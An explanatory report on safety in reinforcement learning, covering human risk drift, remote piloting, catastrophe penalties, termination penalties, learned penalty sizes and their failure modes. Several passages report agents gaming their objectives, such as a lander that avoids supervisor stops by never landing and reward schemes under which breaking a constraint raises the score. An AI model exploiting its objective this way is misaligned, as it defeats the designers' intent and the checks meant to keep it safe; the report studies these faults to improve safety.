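# Artificial stakes for learning agents: catastrophe penalties, constraints, risk aversion, shields and learned fear

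## What are stakes, and how do they hold people back from a safety limit?

Artificial stakes are parts of a machine-learning system that designers add so that the system behaves as if it had something to lose in an accident. A person who would get hurt in an accident has a reason to avoid it, but a learning agent, which is a program that improves its behaviour by trial and error, has no such reason unless a designer builds one in. Designers have tried penalties for catastrophe, limits on expected harm, training objectives that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and separate mechanisms that overrule the agent when it is about to do something dangerous. The comparison with human caution holds only if personal exposure to harm does hold people back, and the evidence for that is thinner than one might expect.

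Two pilots each have to fly the same type of aircraft past a row of tall buildings in a gusty wind. One is on board, and the other flies by camera from a console several kilometres away. Each can fly through a narrow gap or take ten minutes longer to go around. If the aircraft hits a building, the pilot on board will probably die, while the remote pilot will have to write a report.

The pilot on board has stakes, meaning something a decision-maker personally stands to lose if the activity goes wrong. Aviation researchers use a narrower term, shared fate, for cases where the operator suffers the accident along with the machine. Most people would expect the pilot on board to be more careful about the gap. This expectation assumes a braking effect, in which stakes slow or stop a person's movement toward a safety limit.

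### Why work moves toward the limit

Stakes matter only when something pushes people toward a safety limit. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety scientist, gave an influential account of that push in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997). He pictured a workplace as an area with three edges. The firm goes broke beyond the first, and the staff have more work than they will put up with beyond the second. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, past which people can lose control of a hazardous process and an accident can follow. It is called the safety boundary for short, and the distance that a person or a machine keeps from it is the margin.

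Inside the three edges people have a lot of freedom, because no rule or target settles every detail of a job. They use it to try small changes in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. But managers press for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, so the changes that save money or effort tend to last. Together these pressures push work away from bankruptcy and overload and toward the one remaining edge, the safety boundary.

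People can approach a safety limit without being reckless. A mechanic who checks a valve twice finds that one check has always been enough. A scheduler cuts the turnaround time by five minutes and nothing goes wrong.

The lack of visible consequences is central to the account. Engineers protect hazardous systems with several independent defences, so that one failure alone does no harm. As Rasmussen pointed out, someone who violates one defence therefore sees no effect, and how dangerous the violation is depends on what other people are doing to the other defences. As an invented example, suppose a plant has three defences and the staff routinely bypass one. An accident now needs the other two to fail on the same shift, and each fails independently on 1 shift in 20. The chance of an accident is then 1 in 400 per shift, so the staff have about a 61% chance of working 200 shifts, most of a year,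 without an accident to show them the danger.

Rasmussen read the court reports on several disasters in this light, including the Bhopal and Chernobyl accidents and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. In his reading, organisations under competitive pressure had moved toward the accident over time, until a normal variation in somebody's behaviour set it off. The accidents were not coincidences of unrelated failures, and if that trigger had been missing, another would probably have come along later.

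The evidence for this account is limited. Rasmussen offered a conceptual model and a set of accident histories, but accident histories are a biased sample because an organisation that drifted for a while and then stopped does not end up in a court report. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later turned the account into a computer simulation, and the simulated organisation drifted toward the boundary as he had described. This suggests that the mechanism is internally consistent, but it does not show how often real workplaces drift this way, or how fast.

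Rasmussen also noted that safety campaigns can push in the other direction. They create what he called a counter gradient, which helps to maintain the margin, but only for as long as the campaign keeps up the pressure. The form of the push matters as much as its strength. Suppose the pressure for cheaper work takes 2 units off the margin every month. If a campaign gives back a steady 1.5 units, the margin still shrinks by half a unit a month, so a margin of 10 lasts 20 months. Suppose instead that the push gets stronger as the boundary gets closer, and equals 20 divided by the margin. At a margin of 20 it gives back 1 unit a month, so the margin keeps shrinking. At a margin of 10 it gives back 2 units, which cancels the pressure, and the margin settles there.

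So a growing resistance can hold a margin where a steady one could do so only by luck, but the size of that margin depends on how hard the business pushes. If the pressure doubles to 4 units a month, the same growing resistance still stops the work short of the boundary, but at a margin of 5 rather than 10. Ordinary day-to-day variation will then carry the work over the boundary more often.

People respond to where they think the boundary is. Rasmussen drew a separate line for this perceived boundary because, according to Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries*, a software engineer's commentary on the model, nobody knows exactly where the real one lies. A person with a lot to lose may try hard to stay ten units from danger but misjudge where the danger begins.

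### Does sharing the aircraft's fate make a pilot more careful?

Remote flying looks like the natural place to test whether stakes hold people back, because it removes the risk to the pilot's life. James Hing and Paul Oh, engineers at Drexel University, discuss this in a paper in the collection that opens with Valavanis, Oh and Piegl (2008), *Guest Editorial for the Special Volume On Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*. Drawing on conversations with cognitive psychologists, they hypothesised that operators on the ground often fly too aggressively because they do not share the aircraft's fate, which makes crashes more likely. They added that specialists in accident reconstruction had noticed remote pilots making unnecessarily risky manoeuvres.

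As a remedy, Hing and Oh put the remote pilot inside a moving cockpit, because a pilot on board flies partly by feel and eases off the controls when the forces on the body get too strong. The cockpit was a commercial flight simulator that could tilt 25 degrees in pitch and roll and turn continuously. A sensor on the aircraft measured its rotation rate and sent the readings to the ground 20 times a second, and the cockpit moved to match. Hing and Oh wanted to learn, among other things, how this "shared fate sensation" would affect a pilot's decisions and willingness to take risks. They planned to compare Predator pilots who had flown crewed aircraft, Predator pilots who had not, and a group who flew remotely by watching the aircraft from outside.

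They had not yet run those tests when they wrote the paper, and the results they reported concern the equipment. The cockpit lagged behind the commands, especially when turning. In real flights the sensor kept falsely registering an upward pitch, which drove the cockpit to the end of its travel. The paper clearly states the shared-fate hypothesis but contains no evidence on whether it is true.

*Remote control*, by Robert Joslin, a professor at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, has since made stronger claims. It discusses plans to have pilots on the ground take over airliners and air taxis in an emergency. Joslin quotes transcripts of US military accidents in which the crews do sound oddly relaxed. One crew member says, "Okay, interesting. We are falling out of the sky." Joslin also reports that numerous studies have looked at motion cues and that remote pilots manoeuvre less aggressively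 when they have them. He doesn't name the studies or give the number of pilots, the measure of aggressiveness or the size of the effect.

The transcripts are hard to interpret. They come only from flights that crashed, and Joslin does not compare them with recordings of onboard pilots. A flat voice on a tape could mean that the speaker does not care about the aircraft, that the speaker is well trained, or that the screen showed so little information that nobody in the room understood how bad things were.

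Other sources add little on this point. A January 2026 review, *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, credits Wheatcroft and colleagues with the view that a pilot who does not share the drone's fate may fly it more aggressively. The wording is very close to Hing and Oh's original hypothesis. As the review describes it, the experiment by Wheatcroft and colleagues compared decisions made by professional pilots, private pilots, video gamers and a control group at different levels of danger. Professional pilots and gamers performed similarly and were more confident than the other two groups. Because the experiment compared different kinds of people, it cannot isolate the effect of having one's own life at risk.

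*Motion feedback improves performance in teleoperating UAVs* (2014) describes an experiment in which participants hovered a simulated remote vehicle while the researchers varied how strongly they fed its motion back to the operator. The researchers measured how well people hovered and how much they moved the control stick. The improvement was in performance, and someone who hovers more steadily may be just as willing as before to fly through the gap between the buildings.

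Accident rates do show a large gap between remotely piloted and crewed aircraft. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, Alan Hobbs, a human-factors researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, compares aircraft destroyed in accidents, because people report those more reliably than minor mishaps. The US Air Force figures he gives for 2015 are 4.0 aircraft lost per 100,000 flight hours for the MQ-9, a large remotely piloted type, and 0.41 for crewed aircraft. The difference is nearly tenfold, and it had been larger in earlier years.

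Hobbs lists many other causes for that difference, so it should not be attributed to missing stakes. Remotely piloted aircraft often use uncertified parts and have fewer backup systems. Their pilots cannot hear the engine or feel turbulence, and one apparently did not know that the aircraft was upside down shortly before it crashed. Over a satellite link, a pilot may wait a second or more to see the result of a command. One pilot who meant to lower the landing gear shut down the engine instead, because the two controls were next to each other. Any of these problems would raise the accident rate even if the pilot cared a great deal about the aircraft. Near the end of the chapter, Hobbs lists whether the lack of shared fate affects pilots' decisions as an open question.

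A pilot who moves from the cockpit to the ground loses both the stakes and the sensations of flight, and most of this literature doesn't separate the two. A simulator that tilts 25 degrees brings back only the sensations, because the pilot is still in no danger. If Joslin is right that motion makes remote pilots fly more gently, the most likely explanation is that people respond to a signal that gets stronger as the manoeuvre gets rougher, whether or not they have anything to lose. An experimenter could test the two separately by giving some remote pilots the motion, and giving others a still console and a large bonus that they forfeit if they crash.

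If much of people's caution comes from a warning that rises early enough, a designer may be able to give a machine that warning without giving it anything to lose. The machine would need something to lose if caution came only from having something to lose.

Rougher flying may be reasonable when nobody is on board. Hobbs notes that a pilot in a crewed aircraft tries to save the aircraft and the people in it, while a remote pilot with a failing engine may do better to crash on purpose somewhere empty. When NASA flew its Ikhana aircraft over wildfires in the western United States in 2007, planners picked more than 280 places where it could come down. A remote pilot who treated the airframe as if it were his own body might try for a distant runway and put people on the ground at risk. Extra aggression is a failure of caution only when it puts someone other than the pilot at risk, as in Joslin's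 air taxis, where the passengers are on board and the pilot is at a desk.

### People with everything to lose also drift

Rasmussen's cases suggest that stakes do not reliably hold people back, because even people who are fully exposed to a hazard often do not stop well short of it. However, the cases need to be sorted before they can support this conclusion.

The Zeebrugge ferry accident illustrates why. In Rasmussen's reconstruction, a shipyard had added weight to the vessel, truck companies had let excess loads become routine, and the shipping company took too many passengers. Managers put the crew under time pressure and moved the ship to a route with a different berth, which changed the docking procedure. Nearly all of these people were on land and would not have drowned, so their decisions are not evidence about whether stakes restrain people. If anything, they fit the shared-fate hypothesis,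 since the people who did most to reduce the safety margin did not sail.

But the captain and crew did sail, and Rasmussen's diagram includes them too, listing the captain's planning, the crew's working patterns and some unsafe rules of thumb. They took part in the drift even though their lives depended on the ship staying upright. Rasmussen's explanation is that each of them saw only a small piece of the system and none could see how the pieces added up. Fear of drowning does not restrain people much when they see no sign of that danger in their daily work.

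Driving is a clearer example, because drivers can be hurt in a crash themselves. Rasmussen reports that human adaptation frequently cancels out attempts to make a system safer. His main example is anti-lock brakes, citing work by Aschenbrenner and colleagues from 1986, and he cites another study that found similar compensation after planners introduced separate bicycle paths. He does not give the size of the effect in either case. Better brakes are still a success if drivers use up a third of the safety benefit, but if they use up all of it, the brakes only make journeys faster.

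A rough calculation shows how the full version would work. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that slows by 6 metres per second every second needs about 33 metres to stop. With better brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs only 25. The driver could keep the same speed and have the extra 8 metres as a safety margin. Or the driver could speed up to about 23 metres per second (83 km/h), where the stopping distance is 33 metres again. The journey is then shorter, and the stopping distance feels the same as before, but if the car does crash, it hits with a third more energy.

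Researchers disagree about why people do this. In Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, each person accepts a certain level of perceived risk and adjusts their behaviour to stay at it, as a thermostat holds a temperature. Taylor, who studied traffic accidents, thought that drivers were maintaining a level of arousal, and so drove faster when the road got dull. Rasmussen doubted that anyone guides their behaviour by an abstract quantity such as risk. He thought that people work close to the point where they begin to lose control, and find that point by feeling how the car or machine responds.

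The three explanations differ. On Wilde's theory, a safety improvement that people notice will not last unless they also come to want less risk. On Rasmussen's account, the result depends on how approaching the limit feels and how much room there is to recover. He warned that an improvement could even leave people worse off if it made the loss of control more sudden or narrowed the zone in which they could still recover. Drivers learn something when a car slides a little before it spins, but they learn nothing until too late if it grips perfectly up to that moment. All three explanations agree that having one's own body in the car does not stop the adaptation.

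Experience does not reliably correct the error either. In the earlier example of the plant where staff bypass one defence, the real chance of an accident is 1 in 400 per shift. Suppose an operator there starts out thinking it equally likely that the habit is harmless or that it carries exactly that risk. By the rules of probability, the operator should put the chance that it is harmless at 62% after 200 shifts without an accident, and at 92% after 1,000. The operator has reasoned correctly but become more confident in a false belief, while the risk on each shift has stayed the same.

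Near misses show people a failure without the harm it could have caused, which should help, but they are ambiguous. If a second defence fails during a shift and the third holds, workers can log it as proof that the system is fragile or that it works. Someone under pressure to keep production going has a reason to prefer the second interpretation, and the good outcome seems to support it.

Stakes, then, give people a motive to stay back from the boundary without showing them where it is. They probably restrain people when danger is visible and builds up gradually, as when a pilot feels the aircraft strain. There is a much weaker case that they have any effect when several layers of protection hide the danger.

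### What a learning agent has instead

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. At each step the agent is in some state, which consists of the facts about its situation that affect what happens next, such as position, speed and wind. It picks an action, such as turning left. It then enters a new state and gets a reward, which is a number the designer assigns to what happened. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

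The aim is to make the total reward over time as large as possible. This total is the return, and designers usually count later rewards for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after four steps is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or 6.56.

Training works by variation and selection. The agent tries different actions, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make actions that led to higher returns more likely. Rasmussen's account has the same combination of random trials and steady pressure in one direction. But many things influence people in a workplace at once, including fear, habit and pride, while only the return shapes the agent's policy.

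If such an agent flies the aircraft from the opening example, it earns 10 for a delivery and nothing for a crash, which ends the flight. After discounting, the delivery is worth 6.56 through the gap between the buildings, which takes four steps, and 5.31 by the safe route around them, which takes six. If the safe route never fails, the agent does better in the gap as long as it crashes there on fewer than 19% of flights. It would accept that much risk to save two steps because the score treats a wrecked aircraft as no worse than an undelivered parcel.

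The designer can subtract reward for a crash. The designer could also let a crash cancel all of the agent's later deliveries, which gives the agent a kind of survival to lose. Either change is an artificial stake, a term that covers any training objective, constraint or mechanism meant to give an agent a working substitute for stakes.

### Four tests for a substitute

Counting crashes is not enough to judge such a substitute, since an agent that has never crashed can still be so close to the limit that a small disturbance would make it crash. The human evidence suggests asking how the agent's resistance to approaching the limit behaves. The following tests were put together for this report, not taken from the sources above, so that very different methods can be judged by the same questions.

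1. Does resistance grow before the limit is reached?
2. Does it cover hazards nobody listed?
3. Does it refuse to sell safety for reward at a fixed rate?
4. Does it last as skill grows and conditions change?

To judge machines fairly, we need to check how well stakes restrain people in practice, not only in theory.

Stakes create resistance that grows as people approach a safety limit in some settings, but they do this poorly in others. A good example of growing resistance is a pilot who feels the forces build up and eases off the controls. The growth matters because, as the arithmetic about margins shows, a push that stays the same at every distance has no natural stopping point. But resistance can grow only if people get a signal that they are nearing the limit. In a plant with three layers of defence, the staff get no such signal, so they feel the same on the day before an accident as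 they did a year earlier.

Human stakes look most impressive against hazards that nobody has listed. A bird strike, a fire in the hold and a failure that no engineer imagined all threaten the pilot's life, so the pilot already has a motive to avoid them. A reward function scores only what its designer thought to score. Human stakes still have two gaps. People have to suspect a hazard before they are motivated to avoid it, and the motive covers only harm that would also affect them. The pilot's personal stakes don't protect the passengers in a remotely piloted air taxi, and they only partly protect people under the flight path even when the pilot is on board.

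People do trade safety for other things. A driver who speeds up after fitting better brakes has exchanged safety for time. Trading at a fixed rate is dangerous because it sets no limit on the risk. An agent that accepts a 1% chance of disaster for 1 unit of reward, and keeps to that rate, will accept a 50% chance for 50 units, and if the rewards are large enough it will accept any risk. Most people probably don't treat their own lives this way. Someone who takes a slightly dangerous job for slightly higher pay would not accept near-certain death for any salary, because the extra pay they require rises steeply with the danger. For small risks, though, especially those repeated every day, people come close to trading at a fixed rate, and Rasmussen's drift happens in that range.

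Human stakes pass the last test only in the sense that the stake itself does not wear out, because a pilot with twenty years of experience has as much to lose as a beginner. But the safety margin shrinks as skill and better equipment make the same manoeuvre feel easier and people respond by working closer to the limit. This is why Rasmussen had little faith in large margins, which he expected to erode unpredictably under pressure. He thought it more promising to make the boundary visible and let people practise near it, and he suggested that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a wide margin from one nobody can see.

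## How large must a catastrophe penalty be, and how much distance does it buy?

The simplest artificial stake is a catastrophe penalty, a large negative reward that the agent gets when it reaches a catastrophic state. Without one, the delivery agent would accept a crash on up to 19% of its flights through the gap. Suppose the designer subtracts 100 for a crash, at the moment the parcel would have arrived. The agent then prefers the gap only if it crashes there on fewer than about 1.7% of flights. With a penalty of 1,000, the threshold is about 0.19%. A bigger penalty lowers the crash rate the agent will accept, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

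Designers still tend to choose penalty sizes case by case. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which the penalty for a safety violation varies by environment, and predicts that an agent with only that penalty will do poorly on safety.

### Ending the episode is already a penalty

Agents usually train in episodes, which are separate attempts at a task, such as one flight. Many designers end the episode when the agent crashes. This costs the agent something even if nobody subtracts any reward, because it loses everything it would have earned afterwards. If each step pays at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the most it can earn from any point onward is

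1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

So if rewards are never negative, the lost return cannot exceed 100, and it is often much smaller. An agent that expects 0.2 per step can lose only 20. Limited liability caps shareholders' losses in a similar way.

Common test problems rely on this hidden penalty. The three simulated robots in *SafeExplorer* (2026) lose mostly future reward when they fall. On the step when they fail, HalfCheetah, a running robot, loses 1 point, and the four-legged Go1 gets 0. Ant, also four-legged, still collects its usual bonus of 1 for being healthy, minus small deductions for effort and contact.

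*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) turned this into a general way to handle safety constraints, in which the episode ends as soon as the agent breaks one. But this rule treats trivial and severe violations alike. According to *CaT* (2024, short for "constraints as terminations"), it can make a walking robot too conservative, and the robot learns little about how to recover because the episode ends at the first violation. CaT instead gives each violation a probability of ending all future reward, proportional to the violation's size. If the agent would otherwise collect 100 more reward, a small violation with a 5% probability lowers its expected reward by 5, and a large one with a 50% probability lowers it by 50.

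*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses the same method to train a system that catches a tumbling object and steadies it. Training checks for violations at every step, so the agent cannot make up for one hard impact by behaving well during the rest of the episode. But the penalty starts only once the agent has broken the constraint. A designer who wants it to start earlier has to set the constraint some way short of the real danger.

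Ending an episode penalizes an agent only if the agent expects positive total reward from continuing. *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (Traue, Book and colleagues, 2019) describes software for training motor controllers that ends an episode when the motor exceeds a safety limit. It offers rewards between −1 and 0, or a shifted version between 0 and 1. Suppose a controller on the negative scale expects to lose 0.5 on every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its future is worth −50, so it gains by exceeding the limit unless the penalty is more than 50. A penalty of 100 would always be enough, because at this discount factor, rewards between −1 and 0 can't add up to less than −100.

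A subtler version of this fault can appear in CaT. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that the method shrinks penalties along with rewards. If a step gains 1 for progress and loses 3 for rough movement, its total is −2. A violation with a termination probability of 0.5 halves that to −1, so breaking the constraint improves the agent's score for the step. The paper proposes making every reward zero or positive, and rewarding smooth movement instead of penalizing rough movement.

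### How far back does the agent settle?

A designer who wants a crash to count for more than the future reward it forfeits has to add an explicit penalty. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much distance the penalty adds.

An agent chooses a margin m and keeps it. Each unit of margin costs g in reward per step, because the wider route is slower. The probability of a crash on any step is p₀·exp(−k·m), where p₀ is the probability at the safety boundary and k describes how quickly the danger fades with distance. A crash costs a fixed amount C, after which the agent carries on. Its average loss per step is then

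g·m + C·p₀·exp(−k·m)

The first term rises with the margin and the second falls. Their sum is smallest where one more unit of margin costs exactly as much as it saves in crashes, which happens when g = k·C·p₀·exp(−k·m). Solving for m gives

best margin = (1/k)·ln(k·p₀·C/g)

crash probability at that margin = g/(k·C)

With k = 2, g = 1 and p₀ = 0.1, the results for different penalties are as follows.

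| Penalty C | Best margin | Crash probability per step | Expected crash cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.65 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.80 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
| 200,000 | 5.30 | 0.0000025 | 0.5 |

A penalty of 5 or less adds no margin, because the first step back loses at least as much reward as it saves in expected penalties. Above that, each tenfold increase in the penalty adds 1.15 units of margin and cuts crashes by a factor of ten. To double the margin from 2.65 to 5.30, the designer has to multiply the penalty by 200.

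In the last column, the agent's expected loss from crashes stays at g/k, or 0.5 per step, however large the penalty is. This is because the agent crashes exactly one tenth as often when the penalty is ten times larger.

The penalty does well here on the first of the four tests, whether resistance grows before the limit. At a margin of 2.65, one more unit of distance is worth 1 per step to the agent, which equals what the agent gives up for it. That value rises to about 27 at a margin of 1 and to 200 at the boundary. But the resistance grows because the danger rises gradually as the agent gets closer, and the penalty only multiplies that rise.

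The penalty does worse on the third test, which is whether the agent refuses to trade safety for reward at a fixed rate. A crash always offsets C units of reward, whether the agent has had no crashes or a hundred. If the reward for cutting close doubles, so that g is 2, the margin under a penalty of 1,000 shrinks from 2.65 to 2.30 and crashes become twice as common. The workplace margin shrank in the same way when the pressure for savings doubled.

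These results depend on how the danger falls with distance. If gusts never carried the aircraft more than 2 units off course, any sufficiently large penalty would make the agent keep a margin of exactly 2 units. If the danger fell slowly, for example as 0.1/(1 + m)², the best margin would be 4.85 for a penalty of 1,000 and 11.6 for a penalty of 10,000. The extra distance would be much greater, but crashes would fall by a factor of only 4.6. The size of the penalty is therefore not enough to predict how far back the agent will stay without knowing the shape of the hazard.

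Experiments show a similar trade-off, although they rarely measure the margin directly. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) compares agents trained with a low and a high penalty on two simulated tasks. In one, a vehicle had to follow a winding path that swung 2.5 metres to each side, but the safe lane extended only 1.8 metres, so following the path perfectly meant leaving the lane. Raising the penalty increased the share of safe episodes from 1.8% to 100% (all 10,000), but it also increased the typical sideways error from 0.53 to 1.11 metres.

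Some of the high-penalty agent's extra error was unnecessary for safety. A method in the same experiment that corrects unsafe actions as the vehicle moves also kept every episode safe, with an error of only 0.53 metres.

In the other task, a drone had to follow a vertical loop under a ceiling that cut off the top of the loop. The high penalty raised the share of safe episodes from 47.3% to 99.9% and reduced the largest breach of the ceiling from 62 centimetres to 4 millimetres, but some episodes were still unsafe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, describes the extreme case, a rule that the agent must never fail, as a problem with infinite costs or an allowance of exactly zero. In the margin illustration, an infinite penalty would send the agent infinitely far away.

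### The smallest penalty that is large enough

In many tasks, the agent chooses between a few distinct routes instead of from a smooth range of distances, and a finite penalty can be enough to make the safest route optimal. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) defines the minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy safe, whatever the task rewards are. A policy is safe in this sense if it makes the probability of reaching an unsafe state as low as the environment allows, which may still be above zero.

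In their simplest example, the agent can either reach the goal in two steps, losing 1 on each, or step straight into an unsafe state that ends the episode. If the penalty for the unsafe step is also 1, the optimal policy is to take it, because the agent loses 1 instead of 2. If that penalty is above 2, the optimal policy is to go to the goal.

The general formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter is the longest time, on average, that an agent can take to reach an end state, over all starting points and all policies that eventually finish. The controllability is a number from 0 to 1 for how much the choice of policy changes the chance of a safe ending. In most cases the formula is

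minmax penalty = (highest reward − lowest reward) × diameter / controllability

An agent that ends an episode early can gain at most the full range of rewards on each step of the longest journey, whose length is the diameter. Choosing the safer policy lowers its chance of incurring the penalty by at least the controllability. The penalty multiplied by the controllability must therefore exceed this maximum gain. In the walk, the rewards range from −1 to 0, the diameter is 2 and the controllability is 1, so the penalty must exceed 2. If randomness in the agent's moves halved the controllability, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

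Dividing by controllability can make the penalty very large. For a task with the same range of rewards and a diameter of 100, where the safer route lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, the formula gives 100/0.01, or 10,000. The same division is why no finite penalty is enough in the margin illustration. Two margins can be arbitrarily close together, so the difference in safety between them can be arbitrarily small, and the required penalty has no upper limit.

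Nangue Tasse and colleagues presented the formula as an exact threshold, but their 2024 poster with the same title instead gives a lower and an upper bound for it. They also report that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all large problems. As a shortcut, they use the agent's own estimates of the future return from each state it visits. The program tracks the highest and lowest of these estimates as the agent learns, and uses the difference as the penalty. If the highest estimate so far is 8 and the lowest is −4, the penalty for the next catastrophe is 12. In the most recent version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (2026), Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues stress that this adds no new settings for a designer to tune.

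The first test of the shortcut used a small grid with a lava square, where a random move replaced the agent's chosen one a quarter of the time. With penalties set by hand, from 0 to 5, agents given small penalties ended up in the lava and agents given large ones took longer to train. The learned penalty struck a good balance between safety and training time. It grew when moves were made more random, but failures still rose because the agent started next to the lava and no policy could avoid every slip.

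A harder test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, where any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. With ordinary training, the robot rushed for the goal and often crashed. It did the same under two methods that limit expected cost, even with the limit set to zero. With the learned penalty, it failed far less often and still learned the task, but it earned less reward.

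Under the formula's assumptions, the agent will not trade safety for any reward available in the task, so it appears to pass the third test. This is because the penalty is higher than anything the agent could gain, so if someone later raises the rewards tenfold, the old penalty may no longer be enough. The learned penalty can adjust if training continues. The theory also covers only catastrophes that end the episode, and it treats them all as equally bad, so the agent has no reason to prefer a scratched fender to a collision with a person.

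### What goes wrong when the penalty is too large?

A small penalty makes crashing worthwhile for the agent, so a designer might make the penalty many times larger. In theory, this does no harm when the agent can avoid catastrophe completely, because it would still choose the highest-earning policy that never crashes. But in practice the agent has to find that policy by trial and error.

Under a common learning rule, the agent keeps an estimate of each action's value and moves it part of the way toward each new result. Suppose it moves the estimate by a tenth of the gap, the action starts at 0, and the first attempt ends in a crash with a penalty of 10,000. The estimate drops to −1,000. If every later attempt brings 0, the agent needs 66 of them before the estimate is back within 1 of 0. It will rarely make those attempts while the estimate is so low, so one unlucky crash early in training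 can keep it off a good route for a very long time.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes an agent that got stuck in this way. It had to cross a grid where water cells carried a failure penalty. It learned to stay safe by moving back and forth between two or three squares near the start, and it did not reach the goal consistently. When it also received its distance from the nearest unsafe cell, it learned an optimal policy. Without that information, the penalty had discouraged it from entering safe parts of the grid as well as dangerous ones. This fits the suspicion from remote flying that a good warning signal matters separately from the size of the loss.

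*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) examined the extreme case in which an agent's only objective is to avoid trouble. A supervisor stopped a simulated lander whenever it came down too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid these stops met its objective perfectly by learning to stay away from the ground, so it never landed.

One possible repair is to change the shape of the penalty as well as its size. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) argues that most penalty methods act only after a violation, so the agent has no reason to stay well inside the limit. But if the agent keeps earning more the further inside it stays, it may never reach its goal. The paper proposes an incentive that levels off as the agent moves further inside the limit.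 In its basic form, the pull toward lower cost has a strength of 1 at the limit, about 0.37 one unit inside it and 0.05 three units inside. The agent therefore meets growing resistance as it approaches the limit, although the limit is on its expected cost and not on its physical distance from danger.

### Most runs contain no crash

An agent learns from a penalty only when it crashes, or comes close enough to crashing for the training procedure to register it. At the best margin for a penalty of 1,000, the crash probability is 0.0005 per step, so about 61% of 1,000-step runs contain no crash (0.9995^1000 ≈ 0.61). In those runs, the agent gets the same rewards it would get if there were no hazard.

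This makes a smaller margin look better than it is. Moving in from 2.65 to 2.0 saves the agent 0.65 on every step but raises its expected loss from crashes by about 1.3, so the change leaves it worse off. But in a batch of 200 steps at the smaller margin, the agent has a 69% chance of seeing no crash, and then it sees only the saving. A training procedure that reacts to small batches will therefore often reduce the margin until a crash reverses the change.

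Raising the penalty makes the evidence even scarcer. An agent at its best margin under a penalty of 1,000 needs about 200,000 steps to estimate its expected penalty from crashes with a typical error of 10%. With a penalty of 10,000, it needs about 2 million steps, and 95% of its 1,000-step runs contain no crash. It may also forget earlier crashes before it has another.

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) trained agents on a 16-square frozen lake without ever letting them visit an unsafe state. A standard agent's estimates for unsafe moves stayed at their starting value of zero, and it overestimated the value of squares near the hazards. A penalty of any size would have made no difference, because the agent never received one. The paper's own method did lower the estimates near hazards.

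Another way around the shortage is to let the agent learn from predicted crashes, which can be frequent even when real ones are rare. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma) gives the agent a model of its environment, which it uses to look a short way ahead, and penalizes unsafe futures heavily. This works only if the danger is visible a few steps in advance and the model is accurate enough to predict it.

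### A fine is a price

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) describes a case, well known in economics, in which people treated a penalty as a charge. The study covered 11 private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes picked up their children late. After four weeks of observation, seven randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for a delay of ten minutes or more. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Late pickups at those seven centres rose from an average of about 8 a week to 15 over the twelve weeks of the fine, and averaged about 17 after the centres dropped it. At the four centres that never had a fine, the average gradually fell from 10 to about 8.

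The title suggests that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting and now felt that they were paying for a service. Gneezy and Rustichini gave a more cautious explanation in the version published in 2000. The original agreement did not specify what would happen if a parent was late, and the fine may have changed what parents believed the consequences would be. In the earlier draft, they also accepted that a very large fine might have stopped late pickups altogether.

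The result may not generalise beyond the seven day-care centres in the field study. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the same situation to people in online surveys, and fines reduced the lateness that people expected of themselves. They also did not find the shift in moral concerns that the usual explanation predicts. People may not act as they say they would in a survey, so this does not refute the field study.

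A catastrophe penalty resembles the fine for late pickup in one respect, since it sets how much reward makes a crash worthwhile. If the penalty C is 1,000, the agent will accept one more crash for anything over 1,000 units of reward, as a parent might accept the fine for an extra half hour at work.

The comparison does not extend to the experiment's surprising result, the rise in lateness. Parents already had reasons to be on time, and the fine could have weakened those reasons or changed what parents thought lateness meant. The agent has no earlier sense of obligation for a penalty to displace. If it optimizes properly, a larger penalty can never make it choose a higher crash probability, although a learning agent may still end up with one by mistake.

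Removing the penalty also affects the agent differently from the parents, who went on arriving late after the fine had gone. In the margin illustration, an agent that keeps training without its penalty will move all the way to the boundary, because only the penalty kept it away.

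## What does an agent do with a safety budget?

A designer who uses a safety budget decides how much expected harm to allow, and the training procedure adjusts the penalty for harm to meet that limit. If the designer uses a fixed catastrophe penalty instead, they choose its size and then find out how many crashes result.

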